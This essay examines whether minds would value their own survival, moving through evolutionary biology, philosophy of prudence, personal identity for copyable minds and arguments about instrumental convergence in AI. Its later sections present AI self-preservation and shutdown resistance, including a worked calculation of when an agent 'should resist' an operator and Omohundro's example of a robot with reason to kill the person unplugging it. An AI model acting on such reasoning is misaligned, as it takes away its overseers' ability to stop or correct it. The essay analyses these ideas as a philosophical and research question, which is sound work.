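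Evolutionary psychologists raised a different objection, to the theory's first assumption. Lee Kirkpatrick and Carlos Navarrete argued in 2006 that selection does not build a general instinct for survival, because "stay alive" is too vague to guide an animal. Selection can only favour mechanisms that link particular signs to particular responses. An animal at the edge of a cliff should step back, but a starving animal may have to go somewhere dangerous. Navarrete and Dan Fessler had made a related point about salmon, which Cognition and Culture's *Is terror management theory dying?* quotes. If Alaskan salmon had an instinct to preserve themselves, they would stay at sea in the breeding season instead of swimming up streams lined with grizzly bears.

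In *Human Social Motivation in Evolutionary Perspective*, Buss (1997) adds that human fears are specific too. People readily come to fear snakes, spiders, heights, darkness and strangers, all of which were probably dangerous to their ancestors. He also asks why the knowledge of death should cause terror, when it could just as well cause careful planning or a burst of sexual activity. He doubts that selection would have produced several elaborate ways to reduce one kind of anxiety when a simpler solution, such as feeling less of it, would do.

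Greenberg and his colleagues replied that their theory is compatible with modern evolutionary biology. The theory could work without a general survival instinct. A person who fears suffocation, predators and falling might come to fear death after learning that all of them lead to it. The fear of death would then be a by-product of specific fears, foresight and language, and would never have had a function of its own. This account seems more likely to me, though nobody has tested it directly.

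Another explanation, proposed by Navarrete, is that people who feel threatened defend their group because they need allies. *Death Concerns and Other Adaptive Challenges* reports that Costa Ricans supported their own group's views more strongly after imagining that they were isolated or needed help with a task, but not after thinking about death. Americans showed the same pattern. The explanation is plausible, but the studies date from the same period and use the same kind of experiment as those that failed to replicate, so they need independent replication too.

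### What a longer life is worth to selection

Buss explains that the peacock's tail evolved because it attracts mates, even though it uses energy and attracts predators. Survival matters to selection only through its effect on reproduction, so its importance changes with age, in a way that Hamilton worked out in 1966.

Suppose each animal in a species has one parent and produces one offspring a year from the age of one. Of 1,000 newborns, 400 live to breed at age one, 300 at age two, 200 at age three and 100 at age four, and none lives longer. Together they have 1,000 offspring, so the population stays the same size. Now suppose a gene variant kills every carrier that reaches a certain age, just before it would breed.

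| Age at which the variant kills | Offspring that 1,000 newborn carriers have | Offspring lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 600 |
| 3 | 700 | 300 |
| 4 | 900 | 100 |
| After breeding at 4 | 1,000 | 0 |

Selection acts much more weakly against the variant that kills at age four than against the one that kills at age two, even though each is equally fatal to an animal that reaches that age. Selection does not act at all against a variant that kills only after the last breeding season.

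We can write this more generally. Let lₓ be the chance that a newborn survives to age x, and mₓ the average number of offspring it then has. In a population of constant size, the strength of selection on survival between age a and age a + 1 is proportional to

S(a) = the sum of lₓmₓ over all ages x greater than a

In the example, S is 1 at birth, 0.6 at age one, 0.3 at age two and 0.1 at age three. If 1 per cent more animals survived from age one to two, the 1,000 newborns would have six more offspring in total, but the same improvement between ages three and four would add only one. In a growing population, later births count for even less, because offspring born early can start breeding sooner.

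Selection on survival is constant until reproduction begins and weaker at every later age at which animals still breed. In the example, 400 of 1,000 newborns live to age one, and those 400 share 1,000 births. A variant that kills at birth and one that kills just before the first breeding season would therefore each prevent 1,000 births. The biologist Ronald Fisher had suggested that the force of selection at each age follows an individual's remaining reproductive prospects, which rise during childhood, from one expected offspring at birth to 2.5 at age one. That would imply stronger selection to protect one-year-olds than newborns, but the survivors' higher prospects exactly make up for their smaller number. *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing* recounts that Hamilton thought Fisher's suggestion was a mistake, and one that the biologist Peter Medawar had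 partly repeated.

Selection can even favour a variant that shortens life. Suppose carriers have 600 offspring instead of 400 at age one, but all die before they reach age four. They have 600 + 300 + 200 = 1,100 offspring in total, 10 per cent more than non-carriers, so the variant spreads. George Williams proposed in 1957 that bodies age partly because of such variants, which help early in life and do harm later.

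The formula counts only births, a serious omission for a species whose young need years of care. A mother who dies the day after her last birth may lose the baby as well. Mirkka Lahdenperä and colleagues found in 2004 that women in pre-industrial Finland and Canada had about two more grandchildren for every ten years they lived beyond the age of 50. Selection could have favoured survival in women who could no longer bear children, though the pattern could also arise if healthier families had both longer lives and more children.

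Weaker selection in old age explains why bodies decay, but it does not imply that old people would stop wanting to live. A man of 85 panics in a smoke-filled room because he still has the fear response that protected him at 20. Selection would remove that response from old people only if keeping it reduced their own reproduction or that of their relatives.

### Animals that die after breeding

Most Pacific salmon breed once and die within a few weeks. They stop eating on the way upstream, live off their own tissues and put their remaining energy into eggs, sperm and fights over nesting places. Reproduction uses up bodies that could have lasted longer. O. H. Robertson reported in 1961 that some kokanee salmon he castrated before they matured lived to eight, though kokanee normally die at about four.

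Dying after one breeding season can leave a female with more offspring than surviving would, because her chance of a second season is small. Suppose a female who puts all her energy into breeding lays 3,500 eggs and dies, while one who keeps enough energy to return to the sea lays 3,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of breeding again. The second female can expect to lay 3,000 + 0.05 × 3,000 = 3,150 eggs, 350 fewer than the first. The female who dies is not an evolutionary altruist, because the effort that kills her also gives her more offspring.

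Nearly all male antechinuses, which are small Australian marsupials, die before their young are born. All the females in a population come into season during the same few weeks, and the males mate for up to 14 hours at a time while their stress hormones rise so high that their immune systems fail. Diana Fisher and colleagues argued in 2013 that competition between males' sperm drove this evolution. Females mate with several males, so a male who puts all his energy into mating fathers more young, and few males would survive until the next season anyway. Females have to stay alive to nurse the young, and some breed again the following year.

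In some spiders, the young eat their mother. Kil Won Kim and colleagues found in 2000 that in one such species, *Amaurobius ferox*, eating the mother made the young heavier and more likely to survive. Mothers could lay again if the researchers removed them in time, but Kim and his colleagues concluded that a mother leaves more surviving offspring by feeding herself to her first brood than by producing a second.

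All of these animals protect themselves earlier in life. A salmon spends years avoiding predators at sea, and a spider runs from a bird. Their mechanisms for self-preservation stop working, or other mechanisms override them, when survival no longer adds enough to reproduction.

### Organisms and cells that die for relatives

A mother spider who feeds her young with her own body helps pass on her genes. In *Stegodyphus dumicola*, an African spider that lives in colonies, Anja Junghanns and colleagues reported in 2017 that females who have never mated also feed the young, which eventually eat them. These females have no offspring of their own, but members of a colony are usually close relatives. Under Hamilton's rule, their deaths can therefore still spread the gene variants behind this behavior.

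The same explanation applies to the honeybee worker's fatal sting. Workers can lay eggs that would become males, but other workers eat nearly all of them. A worker that dies therefore loses almost no offspring of her own, and c in Hamilton's rule is close to zero. The old queen mates with many males, which lowers the worker's average relatedness to the new queens she protects to about 0.29 if there are 12 fathers. Even so, almost any benefit to the colony's reproduction, multiplied by 0.29, exceeds c. The main loss from her death is the work she would have done for the same relatives.

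In 2018 Alice Laciny and colleagues described *Colobopsis explodens*, an ant from Borneo. When a worker meets an enemy ant, it can contract its muscles until its body wall tears, which covers the enemy in sticky, poisonous yellow fluid and kills the worker at once. Workers of the termite *Neocapritermes taracua* also burst. In 2012 Jan Šobotník and colleagues found that older workers, whose worn jaws make them less useful for gathering food, burst more readily and carry more poison. The value of a worker's survival falls as it becomes less able to help the colony, much as an animal's does in Hamilton's calculation when it has fewer offspring left to produce.

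Some single cells also die so that others can survive. *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a slime mould, lives in soil as separate amoebae. When food runs out, thousands of them gather and form a thin stalk with a ball of spores on top. About a fifth of the cells form the stalk and die. Suppose each of 100 cells would have a 40 per cent chance of reaching new food from the ground, and each of the 80 that become spores has a 60 per cent chance from the top of the stalk. The stalk raises the expected number of survivors from 40 to 48. If all the cells are genetically identical, any such gain is enough for selection to favour the stalk. If they are not, a strain that avoids forming the stalk can spread by using stalks that other strains form. Owen Gilbert and colleagues found in 2007 that cells in wild fruiting bodies were nearly always very closely related, which helps keep such strains rare.

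As the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* develops, 131 of its cells kill themselves at predictable times. Human cells do the same between the fingers of an embryo, and often when a virus infects them. A body's cells all carry the same genes, apart from new mutations, but only eggs and sperm pass those genes on. A skin cell's genes are therefore most likely to reach the next generation if the body stays healthy.

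Cancer cells break this arrangement by surviving and multiplying when they should not. Selection inside the body favours them for a while, but they normally die with their host. The cells of one facial tumour in Tasmanian devils are an exception. They spread between animals through bites and have outlived the devil they came from by decades. Selection can thus favour self-preservation in a cell line whose survival no longer depends on its original body.

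Amoebae and skin cells have no desires, so their deaths are not direct evidence about motives. They do show that evolution can produce living things that don't put their own survival first.

### Conditions behind human self-interest

Selection shaped human self-interest under conditions that do not hold for every organism, and might not hold for other kinds of mind. One of these conditions is that death is irreversible. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares anxiety to a smoke detector, which is worth having even if it often goes off for burnt toast. If running away does an animal 1 unit of harm and a predator would do it 100, the animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is more than one in 100, so most of its alarms will be false. If it could recover from an attack with only 5 units of harm, it should run only when the chance is more than one in five.

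Another condition is that each human, apart from identical twins, has a unique genome. Some aphids live in groups of genetically identical sisters, and in some species, some of the sisters become soldiers that defend the others and never reproduce. But identical genes do not guarantee sacrifice. Nine-banded armadillos are born as identical quadruplets, and W. J. Loughry and colleagues found little sign that they treat each other better than they treat other armadillos. Identical human twins also fear for their own lives. Twins were rare among human ancestors, so selection had little opportunity to build special mechanisms for them. The absence of a condition changes an evolved motive only if it lasts through the many generations in which the motive forms.

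Brett Holland and William Rice experimentally removed competition for mates by pairing each male fruit fly with one female, and reported in 1999 that after 47 generations the males harmed their partners less. A male with one partner for life gains nothing by harming her. Animals without dependent young are easier to find. A sea turtle, for example, buries her eggs on a beach, leaves, and shows no sign of attachment to her young.

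In the table, "observed" means evidence from living organisms supports the entry, and "inference" means the entry follows from reasoning about advantages and disadvantages.

| Condition in humans | What it helps to explain | What changes when it is absent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body that cannot be copied | People guard their own bodies, because their skills, memories and plans die with them | An agent whose knowledge and goals also exist elsewhere loses less when one body is destroyed, and has less reason to protect it | Inference. No known organism copies all it has learned into another body |
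| A unique genome | People usually put themselves ahead of their siblings, and families quarrel over resources | Selection can favour complete sacrifice for genetic copies | Observed in soldier aphids, stalk cells and body cells, but armadillos show that it need not happen. Inference for minds that do not reproduce through genes |
| Irreversible death | Pain and fear begin early and cause many false alarms | Mistakes cost less, so an agent can take more risks with its body | Inference |
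| Rivals for mates and food | People seek rank, and men in particular take risks to get it | Selection for aggression weakens, though an agent may still want resources for other purposes | Observed for harm to mates in fruit flies. Inference for the desire for rank in other minds |
| Dependent young | Parents love their children, and selection favours survival after the last birth | Parents can abandon their eggs, or die soon after breeding | Observed in sea turtles and salmon. Inference that a mind with no history of raising young would lack parental love unless something else produced it |

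## Prudence: whether reason requires concern for one's own future

A mind that lacked every evolved fear might still protect itself if it could work out by reasoning that it ought to. Suppose an intelligent being knows that it will be in agony next year unless it spends a minute today preventing this. It does nothing, because it doesn't care what happens to it next year. This being lacks what philosophers call "prudence", which is concern for one's own future good. If reason requires prudence, the being has made a mistake, and we might expect other intelligent beings to avoid it, however they came to exist. If reason doesn't require prudence, people's concern for their own future may be just another product of natural selection.

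### Hume on what reason can criticise

David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will* (1739), argued that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and the total wouldn't matter to him if he wanted nothing. Reasoning can correct a desire only by showing that it depends on a false belief, as when someone wants a fruit and then learns that it tastes bad, or that the chosen means will not work. Someone who makes neither error can't be unreasonable, even if he prefers, in Hume's words, "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater". On this view, a being that ignores the agony it will suffer next year has made no error of reasoning.

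Hume also explained why people think reason requires concern for one's own future. He counted the love of life, along with kindness to children, among the instincts "originally implanted in our natures". He argued that because these desires are usually calm, people mistake them for conclusions of reason. His view fits well with an evolutionary account of self-concern, though he wrote 120 years before Darwin published his theory.

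The English philosopher Derek Parfit rejected Hume's view. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he claims that there are plain truths about what we have reason to want, and that if we find these truths too strange to believe, we should also give up the idea of reasons for believing anything. This comparison with belief does not settle the matter, because a follower of Hume can answer that desires, unlike beliefs, do not represent the world and so cannot be false.

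### Sidgwick and Nagel on the equal importance of all times

Henry Sidgwick gave the classic statement of the opposing view, rational egoism, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). It holds that each person ought to aim at the greatest happiness over her own life as a whole. Unlike psychological egoism, it is a claim about what people have reason to want, so it could be true even if nobody lived by it. Sidgwick thought it self-evident that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". A person may still give less weight to a distant pleasure because it is uncertain. If she has an even chance of living to enjoy it, she can reasonably count it at half its value, but no less than that merely because it is distant.

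Sidgwick saw that if an egoist can ask why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's, another person can ask why she should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. Parfit developed this into an argument against egoism in 1984. Suppose a minor pain now would prevent a severe pain next year, either for the person who accepts it or for a stranger. Someone completely impartial would accept the minor pain in both cases, while someone guided only by what she wants now might refuse it in both. The egoist accepts it for himself but refuses it for the stranger, so he has to explain why it matters whose pain it is but not when it occurs. He can answer that he is the one who would suffer next year, so he benefits from his own sacrifice. This answer is natural, but it relies on personal identity being important enough to justify the difference.

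The philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to defend prudence in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) without starting from egoism. Suppose a woman will be in Rome in six weeks and will then have a reason to speak Italian. Nagel thinks she has a reason to start learning now, even if learning would satisfy none of her present desires. On his view, the present is only the time at which she happens to be thinking, and is no more real than the day she arrives. If she accepts that her reason to speak Italian will be grounds for action when she is in Rome, she must give it some weight now. Otherwise, Nagel thinks, she fails to see her future self as fully real.

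A person could believe that her future self is completely real and still not care about her, just as a man can ignore a famine abroad without doubting that the victims exist. Nagel accepts the comparison and uses it to argue for altruism, because other people are as real as oneself and their reasons should count too. A mind that found his argument convincing would have to care about others as well as about its own future. If we think the argument fails for strangers, we need a further reason to think it succeeds for future selves.

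### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes on the risks of AI, proposed a view related to Hume's. His orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at finding ways to achieve goals. A very intelligent system could have the final goal of counting grains of sand or making paperclips. It could also have goals that give no weight to its own future good.

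Hume's claim is about which desires are irrational and Bostrom's is about which minds are possible, so an imprudent mind could be both irrational and possible. Bostrom says that his thesis can draw support from Hume's theory of motivation but does not depend on it.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that people who warn about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. When they predict that AI will outperform humans at almost everything, they mean general intelligence, which includes the human ability to think about one's goals and revise them. When they claim that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean only the ability to find ways to achieve a goal. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. On the view they criticise, the program could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that some goals are better than others.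 They see no good reason why it could realise the first but not the second.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to consider a claim is different from being able to conclude that it is true. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the Moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. A system could likewise consider whether another goal is better than its own and reject the idea, because its present goal is the only standard it has for comparing them. A system that wants paperclips will decide whether to care about ecosystems instead by asking which goal would lead to more paperclips, and will usually keep the one it has. In the same way, a being that cared only about the present would decide whether to become prudent by asking whether doing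 so would help it now.

Häggström admits that this reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a stable goal of this kind. The assumption would be wrong if there were objective moral truths, every sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them made every such agent act on them. An argument that all intelligent minds must be prudent would need the same three claims about prudence. Parfit accepts the first but not the third. He told Cogito that a severely depressed person could believe she has a reason to do something, because she will later regret not doing it, and still feel no motivation at all. So even if Parfit is right that imprudence is irrational, we cannot infer that intelligent beings will be prudent.

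Müller and Cannon are right that humans revise their goals, and an artificial mind might do so too, especially if it had several conflicting goals and no fixed way to rank them. That would make its wants harder to predict, but wouldn't make prudence inevitable. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that intelligence and bad goals can go together from the claim that they are likely to. The same distinction applies to prudence, which could be common among artificial minds because of how people train them, even if minds without it are possible.

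### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example of an irrational attitude is a man who cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays, to which he is indifferent. He would choose great agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Monday or Wednesday, even though he knows how much the agony will hurt and that he will be the one who feels it. Parfit thinks he is irrational, because he has a reason to avoid the much worse pain and the fact that it falls on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. He also considers it irrational to put off an ordeal even though delay will make it worse, as people commonly do, but he thinks indifference to Tuesdays is more obviously arbitrary.

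The American philosopher Sharon Street replied in 2009 that the man seems less irrational when we imagine him in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), by the philosopher Richard Chappell, describes two versions of him that Street considers. In the first, his attitude changes at midnight, so on Tuesday he desperately wants to escape the agony he arranged. His earlier and later selves are then in conflict, almost as if a different person occupied his body once a week. In the second, he remains indifferent throughout Tuesday. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that a strange evolutionary history has made him feel detached from pain on that day, as a Buddhist monk might while walking on hot coals. Indy's attitudes are fully coherent, and he never regrets his choice.

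Chappell objects that Indy does not really suffer on Tuesdays, so his choice may be an ordinary attempt to avoid suffering. To remove this complication, Chappell imagines offering Indy a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, while a machine makes him believe it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

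This is a better test than Street's version, because the pain feels the same on both days. But it still relies on our reaction to the man, and Street thinks that reaction reflects our evolutionary history. An injury on a Tuesday reduces an animal's reproduction as much as one on a Wednesday, so selection would not normally produce an animal that ignored injuries on one day of the week. We would find such an animal bizarre whether or not it was making a mistake.

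### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes a more general argument against people who think, as Parfit does, that there are truths about value independent of anyone's attitudes. She calls this view realism. Her argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, mostly by shaping simpler tendencies that people share with other animals.
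2. Realists must say either that this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value, or that it has some relation.
3. If there is no relation, most of our judgements about value are probably false, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If there is a relation, the realist has to explain it by claiming that ancestors who could recognise these truths left more descendants. But this is a poor scientific explanation, because a simpler one is available.
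5. Realists therefore cannot give a satisfactory account of how evolution has influenced human values, and we should reject realism.

To support the first step, Street points out that people everywhere tend to think they have a reason to do what promotes their survival, and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. If humans had evolved more like social insects, they might consider their own survival good only when it was useful to the community. She accepts that her evolutionary claims are speculative and that culture and reflection also influence what people value.

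Street compares the third step to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. A realist may answer that people can correct their values through careful reflection. But we can assess one value only by relying on others, so if selection has distorted most of them, we will be judging by distorted values.

For the fourth step, she compares valuing one's survival to the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. Both lead to behaviour that helps an animal reproduce. This explains why the tendency to value survival spread, and adding that survival is objectively valuable would not improve the explanation.

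The main realist reply denies that selection must have favoured the ability to recognise such truths. David Enoch argued in 2010 that if survival is at least somewhat good, selection would lead creatures to value many things that really are good, because those things help them survive. Their judgements would then be roughly right even if their ancestors never perceived a truth about value. Critics object that in assuming survival is good, Enoch relies on the kind of judgement that Street has put in doubt. His defenders can answer that we also cannot show that our eyesight is reliable without assuming something we learned through our senses.

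Enoch's reply may make realism consistent with evolution, but it would not persuade a mind that places no value on its own survival, because it assumes that survival is good. Realists have a better case with agony, which seems bad to anyone who feels it. Street answers that a sensation counts as pain partly because the creature feeling it wants it to stop, so its badness depends on an attitude. But even if agony is objectively bad, this supports only a concern to avoid suffering, and a being that no longer exists does not suffer.

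### Which future counts as one's own

Prudence also requires some way to tell which future is one's own. Parfit imagined a machine on Earth that records the exact state of a traveller's body, then destroys the body, while another machine on Mars builds a perfect replica from new matter. The replica has the traveller's memories. In a second version, the machine leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so he can talk to his replica on Mars while knowing that he will die within days. Most people would find little comfort in the replica's good health. Parfit thought the traveller should regard this as about as good as ordinary survival, because someone will continue his memories, plans and character.

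Parfit's argument from division supports this view. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with all his memories. They are two different people, so they can't both be him, and there is no reason to say that he is one rather than the other. Parfit told Cogito that the man would therefore cease to exist, but that his relation to each of the two would contain everything that matters in ordinary survival. If so, people's own continued existence is not what they have reason to care about in their future. Parfit acknowledged that this is very hard to believe.

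In 1970, Bernard Williams described a case that suggests the opposite. Someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but that he will first replace your memories with another person's. You would probably still be terrified, as if what mattered were your body rather than your memories. Human ancestors never met anyone whose memories and body had separated, so selection could not have prepared people for such cases. Neither reaction is a reliable guide to what other kinds of mind should care about.

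For a mind that people could copy, pause, merge or restore, these cases would be ordinary. Such a mind might care about at least four things. One is a running process, the particular computation now taking place. Another is a stored pattern, the exact data from which the process can start again. A third is a character, a set of values and habits that different data could produce. A fourth is a lineage, a series of versions, each developed from an earlier one.

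| Event | Running process | Stored pattern | Character | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator pauses the mind for a year | Stops, and may or may not count as the same process afterwards | Survives | Survives | Continues |
| An operator deletes one of two identical copies | One process ends | Survives in the other copy | Survives | Continues |
| The mind crashes and an operator restores yesterday's backup | Ends | Loses one day's changes | Almost certainly survives | Continues from yesterday |
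| Two copies with different memories merge | Both may end | Both original patterns disappear unless someone saved them | Survives if the copies had similar values | Two branches join |
| Engineers retrain the mind to have new values and keep no backup | Ends | Disappears | Disappears | Continues |

Two minds with the same abilities could therefore act differently to preserve themselves. One that cared about its running process would resist a pause, while one that cared only about its character might accept deletion if another system shared its values. Parfit thought that in such cases we could know everything that will happen without knowing whether the same person survives, and that there would be nothing more to discover. If he is right, a mind could not work out by reasoning which of these four things is its true self, and its concerns would depend on how it acquired them.

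Philosophers have begun to ask the same question about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A company stores such a model as a file of numbers and can run it in many conversations at once. In a 2025 paper, David Chalmers argued that what people talk to when they use a language model is best understood as something closer to a conversation, which can move between machines and resume after a pause, than to the file or a particular machine. Jonathan Birch warned in the same year that the impression of one lasting conversational partner is an illusion, since different data centres may process successive replies. He thinks that if these systems have any experience at all, it might consist of brief flickers. On Chalmers's account, deleting a conversation could end something that had aims of its own, at least in a loose sense, whereas something that lasted only for a flicker would have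 almost no future to be prudent about.

### Whether ending is bad for a being with no wish to continue

In a 1973 essay, Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. Some are conditional on being alive. A man may want dinner tonight if he is still alive, without wanting to stay alive in order to eat it. Others, which Williams called categorical, are not conditional in this way and give a person a reason to go on living. A woman who wants to finish her novel has a reason to live long enough to finish it. Williams thought death is bad for people when it prevents them from satisfying categorical desires. His example of a person without them is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. A potion has kept her at 42 for 300 years, and she has become so bored that she refuses to take it again.

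On Williams's account, ceasing to exist would not be bad for a being that had never had a categorical desire. But a teenager might be so depressed that she wants nothing from the future, even though she would recover within months and live happily for decades. Her death would surely be bad for her. Nagel explained this kind of loss by the good things a person would have had if she had lived, whether or not she wanted them when she died.

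Nagel's account also applies to a being that has never wished to continue, if its future would contain pleasure or anything else good for it. On either account, a mind with no such future and no wish for one would lose nothing by ending. Other people might still regret its loss, or it might leave a task unfinished.

Even a categorical desire may not require its holder to survive. A mother who wants to see her daughter grow up must live to see it, but if she only wants her daughter to be safe, someone else could protect the girl. Similarly, a mind that can be copied and wants a theorem proved can leave the work to its copy. That desire gives it a reason to protect itself only when its survival makes the proof more likely.

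## Self-preservation as a means to other goals

Most goals take time and effort to achieve, so minds with very different goals could share a reason to stay in existence. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument about AI in *The basic AI drives* (2008). His main example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win any more games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

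Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term instrumental convergence for the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying in existence, keeping their present goals and acquiring resources. Omohundro had called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word misleading, since people with all sorts of goals fill in their tax returns without having a drive to do it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the argument with a robot that is told to fetch coffee and can't do so if it is dead.

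We can set out the argument in six steps:

1. An agent has a final goal that depends on what happens in the future.
2. The goal is more likely to come about if the agent still exists, because the agent can then work towards it.
3. The agent can foresee this, and it chooses whatever does most for its goal.
4. It can do something to stay in existence that would help the goal more than it would harm it.
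5. The agent will therefore act to stay in existence.
6. The first four steps are true of a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so agents with very different goals will tend to protect themselves.

The argument doesn't involve evolution or fear, or require an ultimate desire to live. Bostrom points out that an agent designed to place no final value on its own survival would still have a reason to survive for the sake of whatever it did value. Such an agent would protect itself differently from an animal. A person can walk into a tank of nitrogen without feeling alarm, whereas an agent that protects itself by reasoning would avoid the tank if it knew some chemistry. But the agent would have no reflex to save it from dangers it failed to foresee.

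The assumption that the agent chooses whatever does most for its goal is a strong one. In a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro defended it by describing someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could therefore spend all her money travelling in circles. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, so he expected economic competition and natural selection to remove them. He expected AI systems that can modify themselves to remove even those that nobody had exploited yet. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney makes the same assumption in his model but is sceptical of arguments that every capable agent must satisfy it.

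### What resisting a shutdown is worth

Suppose an agent will succeed at a task with probability 0.9 if it keeps running and 0.1 if an operator stops it. There is an even chance that the operator will do so. If the agent lets events take their course, its chance of success is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

If the agent could make sure it kept running, its chance of success would be 0.9. Resisting can therefore raise its chance by as much as 0.4. If success is worth 100 units to the agent, it should resist when it loses less than 40 units by doing so, and give way when it loses more. If resistance would only halve the operator's chance of stopping it, the gain is 20 units.

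The gain depends on what happens to the task after the agent stops. Other agents may carry on with it, as the table shows.

| What follows if the operator stops the agent | Chance of success if it does not resist | Chance if it makes sure of running | Gain from resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task will probably fail (success 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A copy takes over, but may not share the goal (0.72) | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
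| An equally good successor takes over (0.9) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A better successor takes over (0.95) | 0.925 | 0.9 | −0.025 |

The figure of 0.72 comes from an agent that is 80 per cent sure its copy will pursue the same goal as well as it would, and expects no success otherwise. Omohundro (2013) says in *Rational agents have universal drives* that having copies makes losing any one of them less serious, but that each will usually still want to preserve itself because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. If its successor would be better at achieving the goal, the agent does best by letting the operator stop it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a more extreme case, where the weaker of two AI systems with the same goal decides to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control.

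The gain also disappears if the agent's goal is to do the task only as long as its operator wants it done. Once the operator tells it to stop, finishing the task no longer serves its goal.

How much an agent loses by resisting also depends on its goals. Omohundro warns that if a roboticist keeps trying to unplug the chess robot, the robot will have a reason to kill him, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. A robot that also cared about people could lose far more than 40 units by killing him.

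### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a mathematical version of the argument, which Tarsney describes as the closest precedent for his own. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. It tries to get the largest total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy gets the most reward. Turner and his colleagues asked which actions are optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to states.

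Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one final state, or stay on and later settle in any of three other final states. It is patient enough that only the final state matters. If the four states have four different rewards, we can shuffle those rewards among the states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the optimal policy is to stay on. With nine other final states instead of three, staying on would be optimal in nine-tenths of the shufflings. Turner and his colleagues proved that this pattern holds in a large class of environments. Roughly, if one action keeps open all the possibilities that another does, or an equivalent set, plus some more, it is optimal for at least half of the shufflings of any set of rewards.

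The theorem describes optimal policies, which training rarely finds in real systems. Counting shufflings is also a poor way to predict what developers will build, because they do not assign rewards at random and could, for example, give the highest reward for shutting down on request. The result also depends on how finely we describe the world. The example has one state for shutdown and several for staying on, but many things can happen after someone switches off a machine, and an agent might prefer some of these outcomes to others.

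### Gallow's agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests instrumental convergence in a model that allows for such preferences. He first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Bostrom claims that survival and resources would be useful to most agents, and concludes that most agents are likely to pursue them. To draw that conclusion, we would also need to know the costs and risks of pursuing them, and what else the agent could do.

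Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires by giving every possible outcome a number for how well it would satisfy her, and draws the numbers at random under three conditions. All outcomes have the same expected number, each number is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it, and the numbers are independent of one another. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected value for her. An outcome includes how she got there, so she might want to calculate the digits of pi and dislike taking time off to conquer the world.

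If Sia faces a single choice between any two options, with no later choices to make, she is equally likely to prefer either. For every set of desires that favours the first option, there is an equally probable set with her likes and dislikes reversed, which favours the second by the same amount. So if her single choice is between staying in existence and ending, she is equally likely to choose either. Her desires may concern what happens after she is gone, and Gallow's conditions don't favour futures that contain her.

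When Sia has more options or faces later choices, Gallow finds three biases. One is that she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one of three acts has a certain result, while each of the other two has four equally likely results. If each result is given a random value, the value of an uncertain act is the average of four random numbers, which tends to be closer to the middle than a single number. The certain act is therefore the best of the three more often than either of the others, and also the worst more often. If the values follow a normal distribution, Sia chooses the certain act about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent. This bias does not particularly favour survival. Gallow notes that if Sia is very disruptive, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life.

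Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, and can first change her desires so that she will be sure to choose the first. If she keeps her desires, she can take whichever prize she likes better, whereas changing them means she gets the first prize with changed desires. If each of these three possible outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she does better by keeping her desires two times in three.

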